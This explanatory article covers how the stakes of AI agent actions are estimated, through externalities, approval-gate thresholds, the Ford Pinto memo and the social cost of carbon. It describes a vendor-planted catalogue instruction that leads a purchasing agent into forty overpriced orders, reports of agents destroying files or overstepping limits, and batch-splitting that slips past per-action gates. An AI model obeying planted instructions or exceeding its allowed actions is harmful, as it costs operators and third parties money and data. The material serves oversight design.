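# Estimating the stakes of an action when its consequences are spread across many parties

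## What it means to estimate the stakes of an action

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on somebody's behalf by, for example, sending emails, editing files, placing orders or changing code. Some of those actions can do harm, so before the agent acts, a person or another piece of software has to judge how much. The stakes of an action are its expected harm compared with not taking it, summed over everyone it affects. Car makers, regulators and economists were estimating harm to strangers long before AI existed, and much of what we know about how such estimates go wrong comes from them.

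For an agent, the estimate feeds into a gate, which is a check that lets an action proceed, holds it until a person approves, or blocks it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one common design. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second automatically approves low-risk ones, and everything else goes to a human. The rules sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. People who face too many prompts start to approve them by reflex, so sending every action to a human doesn't work.

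Reversibility, meaning how fully someone can undo an action's effects, is the easier property to see. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents ask permission, contrasts moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. The user's instruction covers both actions, but the agent should ask first only if it plans to delete the image permanently. This case is simple because only the user could lose anything. Stakes are harder to estimate when an action affects third parties, people who are neither the agent's user nor its operator (the business or person running it).

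### Harm to people outside the deal

The English economist Pigou gave the classic account of such harm in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Person A does something for person B, who pays for it. In doing so, A also helps or hurts other people, but cannot charge them for the help or be made to compensate them for the harm. Pigou's example is factory smoke. The factory's customers pay for the goods, while the townspeople, not the factory, pay for the extra laundry, cleaning and lamplight that the smoke makes necessary.

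Economists now call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. A lamp over a private front door, for example, benefits passersby by lighting the street. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* traces the idea a little further back, to Alfred Marshall's "external economies".

Smoke is also a diffuse harm, small for each person but possibly large in total. The extra washing it causes is hardly worth a complaint from one household, but across a whole town it may cost more than a cleaner chimney. The FTC, the U.S. federal consumer-protection agency, recognized this kind of harm in its 1980 policy statement on unfair business practices. It said it was not concerned with trivial harms, but added in a footnote that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

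Pigou saw that A and B cannot fix the problem by rewriting their contract, because the injured people are not parties to it. He turned to the state, which can tax the harmful activity or subsidise the helpful one. A tax of the right size makes the outsiders' loss a cost to the decision-maker. A gate can do something similar for an agent, before the harm rather than after it, if the estimate includes the outsiders' loss.

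The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026) applies the idea to agents and calls it "externality of action". Its example is an imaginary purchasing agent that a manufacturer lets place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor plants an instruction on its catalogue page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders with that vendor, at 20% above the market price, before anyone checks. The manufacturer loses money, and so does the rival vendor, which had no say in what the agent was allowed to do. If the parts matter for safety, the factory's workers may also bear some of the risk.

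### The estimate in symbols

Number the affected parties and call a typical one *i*. The stakes *H* of an action are then

$$H = \sum_i p_i\, s_i\, w_i \;-\; \sum_i p_i^{0}\, s_i^{0}\, w_i^{0}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that the action harms party *i*, $s_i$ is the size of that harm if it occurs (in dollars, say), and $w_i$ is a weight for delay, equal to 1 for harm that occurs today and usually lower for later harm. The second sum, with the small zeros, is the same calculation for the case where the agent does not act. A party who faces several harms has a term for each.

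This formula includes two properties that gates commonly check, scale and reversibility. Scale, the number of people or systems an action affects, is the number of terms in the first sum. Reversibility mostly affects $s_i$. If somebody can undo the action, the harm shrinks to the harm done before then plus the burden of undoing it.

An estimate of *H* can go wrong in six ways, and each damages a different part of the formula.

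| Error | What goes wrong | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | Affected people are missing from the count | The list of parties |
| Aggregation error | Each small harm, or each single action, counts as zero when the sum is not zero | The summation |
| Timing error | Late harm gets too little or too much weight | $w_i$ |
| Valuation error | A harm in the count has the wrong price or severity | $s_i$ |
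| Baseline error | The comparison uses the wrong picture of what would have happened otherwise | The second sum |
| Probability error | The estimate misjudges how likely a harm is, above all a rare and large one | $p_i$ |

Boundary and aggregation errors are easy to confuse because both leave harm out of the estimate. A factory owner who never thinks of the townspeople makes a boundary error. If the owner lists every household but counts each laundry bill as negligible, and so arrives at a total of zero, that is an aggregation error. The purchasing agent's case shows that aggregation errors can also occur across actions. On an order of 50,000 rupees at a 20% markup, the overpayment is about 8,300 rupees, which a reviewer might approve. Forty such orders waste about 333,000 rupees.

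Baseline errors can make the estimate too high or too low. If an agent deletes a file that the system was going to erase that night, the two sums nearly cancel, and a gate that ignores the second sum will overstate the harm. An operator can also understate the harm by excusing the agent on the grounds that an imagined careless employee would have made the same mistake. Timing errors come mostly from the choice of discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an estimate reduces future harm.

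Because the formula adds up averages, it treats a 10% chance that everyone loses a dollar together the same as an independent 10% chance for each person, although the first is far more likely to end in disaster. It also counts a dollar lost by a poor person the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. Anyone who cares about those differences has to build them into the sizes $s_i$ or add a separate rule.

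### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a gate has an estimate *H* and must choose between releasing the action and holding it for a person to check. Let *c* be the cost of the review and *q* the chance that the review stops a harmful action. If the gate releases the action, the expected harm is *H*. If it holds the action, the operator pays *c*, and a share 1 − *q* of the expected harm still gets past the reviewer. Holding is the cheaper choice when

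$$c + (1-q)H < H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad qH > c.$$

Dividing by *q* gives a threshold: hold the action when *H* is greater than *c*/*q*.

This is a simple version of an old kind of rule for deciding when a machine should hand a decision to a person. The version in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares the model's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies such a rule to a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to endanger salmon. In its illustrative prices, an expert review costs 1, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed warm day costs 100. Because a missed warm day costs so much more than a false alarm, the rule with a perfect reviewer sends a "safe" prediction to the expert whenever its chance of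 being wrong exceeds 1 in 100, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 1 in 3.

Both *c* and *q* take some care to estimate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts waiting time as part of the cost of a question. If a person has a one-in-four chance of replying in any given hour, the agent sits idle for four hours on average. If reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions, the lost benefit belongs in *c* too. The value of *q* depends on how much the gate holds. When it holds a great deal, reviewers tire, *q* falls, and the threshold *c*/*q* should rise.

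Darapaneni and colleagues reach nearly the same rule by asking what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed, assuming that a review catches every mistake. If the actions are independent, it is best to review every action when the expected harm of one exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review none. If an unreviewed mistake feeds into later actions, reviewing only some of them can be best. With their chosen rate of spread, an agent whose harm per action is 80% of the review cost should act unreviewed only about 8% of the time, whereas the simple rule would review none of its actions. The *H* in the gate rule therefore has to include the harm an action causes through later actions.

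### A message to 200,000 customers

An agent working for a shop is about to message 200,000 customers. There is a 10% chance that the message is wrong, announcing a recall of something they never bought, perhaps, and a wrong message wastes a dollar's worth of each reader's time. The harm is immediate, so every delay weight is 1. If the agent does nothing, nobody gets a message, and the second sum is zero. Then

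$$H = 200{,}000 \times 0.10 \times \$1 = \$20{,}000.$$

Suppose a review costs $10 and stops half of all wrong messages. Then *qH* is $10,000, far more than $10, so the gate holds the message.

Now suppose the operator counts only its own costs. A wrong message would cost it $50, the price of sending a correction. Ten per cent of $50 is $5, and half of that is $2.50, so the operator sends the message. It has judged its own cost correctly but ignored the effect on 200,000 people, which makes its estimate too low by a factor of about 4,000.

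If the readers' time is valued at a third of a dollar instead of a dollar, expected harm drops to about $6,667 and *qH* to about $3,333, and the gate still holds the message. The threshold *c*/*q* is only $20, a thousandth of the original estimate, so the gate would release the message only if that estimate were at least a thousand times too high. Reducing the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1% would therefore not change the outcome. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the wasted time would have to lie about 140 years in the future for delay alone to change it.

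An error matters to a gate only when it moves the estimate across the threshold, so its importance depends on the action as well as on the error. With a mailing list of 400 customers, *H* is $40 and *qH* is $20, so the gate holds the message. Valuing the readers' time at a third as much lowers *qH* to $6.67, which is below the cost of a review, so the gate lets the message through. The disagreement over how to value readers' time therefore changes the decision for 400 readers, though it did not for 200,000.

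The gate can also fail when an action is split up. Suppose the agent sends the same text in 2,000 batches of 100. Each batch carries an expected harm of $10, and a $10 review would prevent only half of it, so a gate that evaluates each batch separately releases them all. Reviewing each batch separately would not be worthwhile, since the 2,000 reviews would cost $20,000 and prevent only $10,000 of harm. But the batches all share the same possible mistake, so a single $10 review would cover them all. The estimate should therefore include everything that the same mistake would affect.

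Yu and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy near the decision threshold is what matters. They trained a second model to predict when their river classifier would be wrong, and it ranked the likely mistakes slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869, where 1 is a perfect ranking). Yet using it to choose which days to review cost more, at 0.567 per day against 0.416 for a plain rule based on confidence. When the classifier labels a day safe, the decision depends on estimating risks near 1 in 100, and the second model had only 1,195 days of data to learn them from. It sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the plain rule. The result comes from one river with made-up prices, but it is a reason not to judge an estimate by its average quality.

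A gate can also produce the right result for the wrong reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives a rule that requires an agent to call in a human when its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The handbook treats sending an email as irreversible, so the rule would stop the shop's message if it went by email. It would also stop an email to one colleague. But a confident agent could post a wrong notice on a web page with 200,000 readers without asking, because posting it costs nothing and it is easy to take down. The rule does not include harm to outsiders or the number of readers.

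### How little anyone has measured

The customer example came with numbers, but for real agents, expected harm per unreviewed action, the quantity the gate rule depends on most, is almost unknown. Darapaneni and colleagues say that the parameters of their cost model are "not estimated anywhere" and that their curves only illustrate its shape. In October 2026 they listed harm per unreviewed action among the field's open questions, and said the first empirical contribution the field needs is a measurement of that harm and of the rate at which errors spread in a real deployment.

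*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, including 27 in which an agent took a high-impact action where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports and demonstrations of agents damaging or leaking files. Among the reports where the outcome is known, 40% describe unrecoverable losses, and in 10% the user noticed the harm only later. These percentages cover only reported cases. They can't be used to estimate the chance that the next deletion goes wrong, because nobody knows how many deletions went fine.

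Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Agent Incident Registry* that their 487 records come without a count of the agent runs that produced the incidents, and that their figures on financial loss were too patchy to analyse. The registry also gives each event one record however many people it hurt. This matters for diffuse harm because a mistake that destroys one firm's database counts the same as one that wastes a minute for each of a million people.

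For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) and had its own model, Claude, score each for risk from 1 to 10. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human somewhere in the loop. The sample provides the denominator that the incident lists lack. But the scores measure how risky each action looked, not what harm followed. The analysis also took each call in isolation, so 2,000 batches of the shop's message would have appeared as 2,000 small, unremarkable calls.

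Dividing the incident counts by the tool calls would not give a useful rate, because they come from different agents over different periods. Controlled tests could in principle supply one. To work out the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given attempt, a test has to log how often the agent tries, how often its surroundings let it succeed, and how often it stops or finishes first. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, found that none of 102 published evaluations reported all of this. Even complete data would give only the rate of overstepping, and estimating the stakes would still require working out who was hurt and by how much.

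An operator can make some progress without measuring *H* by starting from the threshold. The cost of a review, *c*, is mostly wages and waiting. The operator can estimate *q* by slipping known bad actions into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. If *c* is $10 and *q* is 0.5, the operator then has to judge whether the action's expected harm to everyone it affects could exceed $20. For a message to 200,000 people, that is an average of a hundredth of a cent per person.

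## The Ford fuel-tank memo and the record of cost-benefit forecasts

Working backwards from a threshold also helps in judging a much older estimate. In 1973 two analysts at the Ford Motor Company, Grush and Saunby, calculated whether it was worth modifying cars to reduce fuel leaks and fires in rollovers, and concluded that the modification would cost far more than the harm it prevented. After the magazine Mother Jones (1977) printed their figures, the memo became famous as proof that a car maker had traded lives for money. The memo did contain a serious error, but much of what people believe about it is false.

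### The arithmetic

Grush and Saunby put a price on each kind of harm the modification would prevent in a year and compared the total with the cost of fitting it to a year's new vehicles.

| Item | Number | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
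| **All harm avoided** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The memo's multiplication is correct, apart from some harmless rounding. In the gate rule's terms, leaving the part off had stakes of about $49.5 million, and preventing that harm would have cost 2.8 times as much.

Deaths make up most of the benefit, so the answer depends mainly on the price of a death. Call that price *V*, keep the other figures as they are, and set benefit equal to cost, in millions of dollars:

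$$180V + 12.06 + 1.47 = 137.5, \quad\text{so}\quad V \approx 0.689.$$

The modification was therefore worth making if preventing a death was worth more than about $689,000, or 3.4 times the value used in the memo. If Grush and Saunby undervalued burn injuries by the same factor as deaths, that threshold falls to about $566,000. With their original values for deaths and injuries, the modification would have been worth making if the hardware cost less than $3.96 a vehicle instead of $11.

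### Where the price of a life comes from

U.S. regulators have since used far higher prices. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, gives the figure that the Department of Transportation adopted in 2013, $9.1 million. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life. They get it by comparing the pay of workers in more and less dangerous jobs, after adjusting for other differences between the workers and between the jobs. Suppose workers earn an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing them. Then

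$$\frac{\$910}{1/10{,}000} = \$9.1\text{ million}.$$

Ten thousand such workers together receive $9.1 million, and on average one of them dies. The figure is the sum of what many people each accept for a small risk, not an amount for which any of them agreed to die. It therefore suits a decision like Ford's, where nobody could know in advance who would be burned.

Consumer prices rose a little more than fivefold between 1973 and 2013. In 2013 dollars, Ford's $200,000 is about $1.05 million, and the break-even value of $689,000, at which the modification's benefits would have equaled its cost, is about $3.6 million. The department's $9.1 million is almost nine times Ford's figure and two and a half times the break-even value. Americans were poorer in 1973, and poorer people generally pay less to reduce a risk, but even half of $9.1 million would have put the benefits above the cost.

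Many people object to pricing lives at all. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, two of the best-known critics, argue that a life is not a commodity, and that a government cannot work out what a death is worth from the pay a worker accepts for a small risk. The objection is especially strong for third parties, such as a child in the back seat of a car with a weak fuel tank, who never agreed to the risk. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has at least agreed to it, though perhaps for lack of a better choice.

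The usual reply is that nobody can avoid putting a price on life. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, writes that society has to make decisions that "at least implicitly value life". Ford had to fit the part or leave it off. Given the memo's other figures, leaving it off meant valuing a life at less than $689,000, even if nobody wrote that number down. The price also cannot be unlimited. Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, imagined a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years. That is $250 million per life, a rate few car buyers would pay for extra safety.

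Every choice about safety implies a price for a life, but wages may not reveal the right one. Viscusi himself suggests that the wage-based figure may be a minimum for deaths from product defects. This dispute doesn't affect the result for the memo, because using $9.1 million per death already reverses the memo's conclusion.

### What the memo was for

"Pinto Madness," a 1977 *Mother Jones* article, accused Ford of leaving a known fire hazard in its small, cheap Pinto for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that fixing it would cost more than it was worth. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Overlawyered, a blog critical of American lawsuits, recommends his paper as the best resource on the case.

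Ford prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, as part of its objection to a proposed rule on fuel leaks. The Pinto had been on sale since September 1970, so a memo from 1973 could not have guided its design. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by every manufacturer in the United States, while Ford built about 485,000 Pintos in 1973. The memo also dealt with rollovers, and the table in Mother Jones had "Static Rollover Test" in its title, but the Pinto was notorious for fires after rear-end collisions.

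Grush and Saunby took the $200,000 from NHTSA's 1972 calculation of what a death costs society. Viscusi mistakenly traces it to typical court awards for a death, which mostly replace the victim's lost income, but his economic criticism still holds because the figure was too low whatever its source. Grush and Saunby therefore made a valuation error. They counted deaths in every manufacturer's vehicles as a loss to society, so they avoided the boundary error described in the legend, in which they weighed the part against the lawsuits Ford might lose.

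The jury in the main Pinto case had other evidence of how Ford weighed costs. In May 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was disfigured by his. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Viscusi says lawyers used the rollover memo in court. The appeal judge's account of the evidence in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981) relies instead on crash tests, testimony and earlier Ford reports. One report, which managers discussed in April 1971, set out how much Ford would save by putting off even minimal fixes to its fuel systems.

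Those fixes were cheap. Tamura lists a smoother axle housing at $2.10, a better bumper at $2.60, and a $15.30 package of changes that would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Tamura had to read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, so the opinion is not a neutral history. Still, a calculation of what Ford saves by waiting leaves out the people in the cars, which is the boundary error that people who repeat the legend wrongly attribute to the rollover memo.

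### Why companies stopped writing estimates down

Viscusi thinks a sound analysis might have angered jurors too. On the memo's figures, each $11 part had about a 1 in 69,000 chance of preventing a death. Jurors at a trial know which car burned, and they compare $11 with the death of a particular person. They never see the people whom a design protected. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, wrote in a case about an escalator injury that the victim appears in court "as a person, not a probability".

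Viscusi argues that such verdicts taught car makers to avoid explicit estimates. General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths, and the published investigations mention no economic analysis of the defect. GM told employees to avoid words such as "defect", and its officials classed the switch problem as a matter of convenience. Viscusi calculated that 13 deaths, valued at $9.1 million each, come to $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the total to $455 million.

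The regulator could fine GM at most $35 million. A company that weighed the recall only against that fine would not have recalled the cars. Viscusi concedes that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused GM's silence, and he knew the number of deaths only in hindsight. But his calculation shows that a rough estimate would have been enough to make the decision.

### Forecasts checked against outcomes

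The Ford memo is one notorious estimate. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examines how accurate cost-benefit forecasts usually are by comparing forecasts for public investments with what happened. According to Conversable Economist (2021), the sample covers 2,062 projects of eight types, including dams, railways and power plants, in 104 countries.

Costs were higher than forecast by an average of 40% for rail, 32% for bridges and 24% for roads, according to Econlife (2021). Benefits fell about 4% short for roads and bridges. ENR, an engineering magazine, gives much larger shortfalls for rail (34%) and bus rapid transit (58%). Suppose planners expect a railway to return $2 of benefit for each dollar of cost. With the average rail errors, the true figure is

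$$2 \times \frac{0.66}{1.40} \approx 0.94,$$

so the railway loses money for society. The forecast ratio was 2.1 times too high. This fits the range that Saïd Business School, Flyvbjerg's department at Oxford, reports for the whole study: forecasters overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200%.

The forecasts also tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* quotes Flyvbjerg and Bester's finding that forecasters did not, on average, overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight types. If errors were equally likely in either direction, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that all eight cost averages would be too low.

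The benefit figures are weaker evidence than the cost figures. They compare first-year results with planners' targets, so they don't measure everything a bridge does for a region over its life, and the samples are small for most project types. Individual projects can also beat their forecasts. ENR reports that in about a fifth of cases, unexpectedly high benefits more than made up for cost overruns, as with Denmark's Great Belt toll bridge, whose benefits were 90% above forecast.

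Forecasters tend to overestimate the costs of regulations. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, reviewed 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules and found that the forecast cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6.

Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated costs partly because firms often invented cheaper ways to comply, especially when a rule gave them a financial incentive instead of prescribing a method. Forecasters also misjudged how much firms would have polluted without the rule, and some firms did not comply. If a rule removes 60 tonnes of pollution instead of the expected 100, it costs less than expected, but it also does less good. An overestimate of cost therefore doesn't prove that the rule was better value than forecast.

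A majority of overestimates also doesn't prove bias. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $80 million and a 10% chance of costing $280 million. Its expected cost is $100 million, but a forecaster who gives that figure will be too high nine times out of ten. With only 25 rules, a few very expensive ones could change whether the forecasts were too high on average.

### The estimator's interest

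The people who supply the numbers also have something to gain. A railway's promoters are more likely to win approval if they forecast low costs and high benefits. Much of the information about a regulation's cost comes from the firms that would have to comply, as Ford would have in 1973, and a high estimate helps them resist the rule. These incentives would explain why cost forecasts tend to be too low for railways and too high for regulations, although neither study isolates their effect.

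Flyvbjerg and Bester mostly blame optimism, saying that planners underestimate the trouble that geology, schedules and changes of plan will cause. Earlier researchers were harsher. The Reason Foundation cites one who called the practice "deception" and another who wrote of "lying with numbers". The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because seeing how similar projects turned out may help an honest optimist improve, but if a promoter is dishonest, someone else has to control the estimate.

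Ford's self-interest does not explain everything in the memo, since the low value placed on a life came from NHTSA, the regulator. Ford's cost estimate of $11 a car is more suspicious. By the late 1970s NHTSA's fuel-leak rule, Standard 301, covered rollovers as well as rear-end crashes, and an early NHTSA evaluation put its cost at $8.50 a car. Prices had roughly doubled since 1973, so that is about $4 in the memo's dollars, close to the $3.96 at which the memo's costs and benefits would be equal. The hardware was not identical, and NHTSA got its cost data from the manufacturers. But on these figures Ford's cost estimate was nearly three times too high, and correcting it alone would bring the calculation to about break-even, even with a life valued at $200,000.

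The benefits of Standard 301 were much harder to check. The early evaluation estimated that the rule prevented 400 deaths a year. A second one in 1990 found fewer fires but no reduction in deaths, and the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, used this result to argue for a tougher rule. Crash records do not distinguish deaths caused by fire from deaths caused by impact, so it is hard to tell who would have survived without the fire. The group also pointed out that deaths in crash fires rose from 1,300 in 1975 to 1,800 in 1988. Over that period the cars on the road were getting older, and older cars burn more often, so the rise doesn't show that the rule did harm. The right comparison is with the same ageing fleet without the rule. NHTSA later estimated that a stricter rear-impact test would save about 23 lives a year once every vehicle met it.

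When someone makes many estimates, a small bias can matter more than large random errors. If each of *n* estimates is too low by *b* on average and varies independently by about *σ*, the total is too low by *nb*, give or take *σ*√*n*. If estimates for 10,000 agent actions are $1 too low on average and vary randomly by $20, the bias adds up to $10,000, while the random errors add up to only about $2,000 because most of them cancel.

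An AI agent that estimates the stakes of its own actions may have the same bias as a project's promoter. If its developer rewards it for finishing tasks, training may favour low estimates of harm, because those let the task go ahead. A separate estimator that gains nothing from the task avoids this source of bias. The operator can also compare past estimates with outcomes and correct later estimates, for example by doubling them if the harm has averaged twice what was estimated. This correction works only if somebody records the harm, including harm to people who never find out which agent caused it.

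## The damage done by one tonne of carbon dioxide

People can estimate a harm even when its victims can't trace it to a source. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a lorry in Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne from a lorry in Dhaka. The warming lasts for centuries, and many of the people it will harm are not yet alive. Economists measure this harm with the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of all the damage, minus any benefits, that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes from the year of its release onwards.

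The U.S. government began to use such figures regularly in 2008 to judge whether rules for cars, power stations and appliances were worth their cost. Its figure for a tonne released in 2020 has since ranged from $1 to $190. Most of that range comes from choices about whose losses to count and how much to discount future losses, and only a small part comes from better climate science.

If $190 of damage is divided among eight billion people, each person's share is about two millionths of a cent. Anyone who ignored harms that small would calculate the total damage as zero.

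### Two runs of the same model

The calculation compares two simulated futures that differ only in the extra carbon dioxide. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) sets out the steps. Analysts start with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300. A simple climate model turns the emissions into a path of global temperature. Damage functions, which are formulas fitted to past evidence, then turn the temperature into money lost through harms such as heat deaths, poorer harvests and flooded coasts.

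The analysts then run the models again with a pulse of extra carbon dioxide in one year. They subtract the first run's damage from the second's, year by year, discount the differences back to the year of the pulse, and divide the total by the number of extra tonnes. The damage in the run without the pulse corresponds to the second sum in the formula for *H*, the harm that would have happened anyway.

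A rough version needs only a few lines. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year. Suppose that each degree of warming lowers output by 2%, the middle of the 1–3% range that Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, give for earlier studies. The tonne then costs the world

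$$0.02 \times 4.5\times10^{-13} \times \$10^{14} = \$0.90\text{ a year}.$$

If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, the yearly loss grows at the same rate. A yearly loss that starts at $0.90, grows at rate *g* and continues indefinitely is worth $0.90/(*r* − *g*) today at a discount rate of *r*. With *g* at 1.5%, that comes to $180 at a discount rate of 2%, $60 at 3% and $16 at 7%. The first two are close to official figures calculated at those rates, partly by luck. About a quarter of the $180 comes from harm after 2300, when the official calculations stop.

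The real models use a range for each of these numbers. Analysts run them thousands of times with different values for growth, the climate's sensitivity and the damage per degree, and a long tail of very bad outcomes pulls up the average. The estimate also depends on the background, even though analysts subtract it, because an extra tonne does more damage in a hotter and richer world. At the same 2% rate, EPA's figure is $190 for a tonne released in 2020 and $310 for one released in 2050.

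EPA says its estimates entirely leave out many harms, including most effects of changed rainfall, damage from extreme weather, ocean acidification and the crossing of thresholds beyond which parts of the climate might change abruptly. Leaving these out gives them a value of zero, so EPA thought its figures were probably too low.

### How much a later loss counts

At a discount rate of *r*, a loss of *D* dollars in *t* years is worth *D*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ today. A loss of $1,000 in 100 years is therefore worth about $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. The corresponding delay weights in the formula for *H* are 0.138, 0.052 and 0.00115.

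EPA's estimate of the harm from one tonne rises from $120 to $190 when the discount rate drops from 2.5% to 2%. The present value of a single future loss would rise by the same proportion only if the loss were more than 90 years away, which gives an idea of how late the harm falls.

The usual way to build a discount rate from its parts is a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, in 1928:

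$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2. The term *ρ* (rho) discounts later effects just because they come later, however rich or poor people are by then.

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is that an extra dollar is worth $c^{-\eta}$ to a person who consumes *c*, so *t* years of consumption growth at rate *g* multiply its value by $e^{-\eta g t}$. The second is that value is discounted for lateness at rate *ρ*, which multiplies it by $e^{-\rho t}$. The product is $e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$, which amounts to discounting at the rate *ρ* + *ηg*.

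Two economists made the dispute over these numbers famous in the 2000s. Nicholas Stern, in a review for the British government, set *ρ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, one of the first models to combine the climate and the economy, set *ρ* at 1.5%, *η* at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives 5.5%. At Stern's rate, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $249 today. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth less than $5.

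Stern's case was ethical. A *ρ* of 1.5% means that a death in 100 years counts less than a quarter as much as a death today, only because it happens later. Ramsey called that kind of discounting "ethically indefensible". Stern kept 0.1% only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before the harm occurs. The White House budget office made a milder version of the argument in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. According to GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, the circular noted that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them, and it allowed agencies to test a lower rate for rules whose effects span generations.

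Nordhaus based the discount rate on what investments earn. Suppose a measure costs $100 today and prevents $1,000 of flood damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, preventing that damage is worth $138 today, so the measure looks worthwhile. But $100 invested at 3% would grow to about $1,922 over the same century, enough to compensate the flood victims in full and leave $922 over. On this view, a government that discounts at less than the market return will choose projects that leave future people poorer than they could have been.

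This argument depends on somebody setting up the fund, leaving it alone for a century and then paying the people whose houses flooded. No government has promised to do that, and money can't compensate the dead. Market rates also differ. According to GAO, the 3% in Circular A-4 was the average return on long-term government debt, after inflation, over about 30 years, while the 7% was the average pre-tax return on private capital, part of which pays investors for bearing risk. EPA moved to 2% in 2023 mainly because interest rates had fallen, so a low rate can be justified without relying on Stern's ethics.

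Uncertainty about future interest rates is another reason to use a low discount rate over long periods. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The $1,000 is then worth either $370 or $7.60 today, and the average is $189. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $52. The single rate that yields $189 is about 1.7%, and it falls further as the period gets longer. EPA therefore let its rates decline over time, and its 2% rate applies only to the early years.

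Anyone who relies on the term *ηg* should also apply its reasoning to people alive today. If a dollar matters less to the rich people of 2126, it also matters less to rich Americans today than to poor Bangladeshis. With *η* at 1, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the income should count ten times as much. For their first government-wide estimate in 2009, U.S. officials nevertheless used only studies that gave every country's dollars the same weight.

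### The American figure since 2008

A court pushed the U.S. government to use the social cost of carbon regularly. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on cutting carbon dioxide. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero". A working group from several agencies then produced common estimates, which it updated until 2016.

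| Period | Whose losses | Discount rate | A tonne released in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To early 2017 | The world's | 3% | $50 |
| 2017–2020 | Mainly those inside the U.S. | 3% | $7 |
| 2017–2020 | Mainly those inside the U.S. | 7% | $1 |
| 2021 (interim) | The world's | 3% | $51 |
| 2023 (EPA) | The world's | 2%, declining | $190 |
| Since May 2025 | – | – | No official figure |

Some published figures differ only because of inflation. Friedman, a journalist, puts the Obama-era estimate at $42, Senator Whitehouse's office (2020) at $45, and GAO at $50. These and the $51 figure of 2021 are all the same estimate in the dollars of different years.

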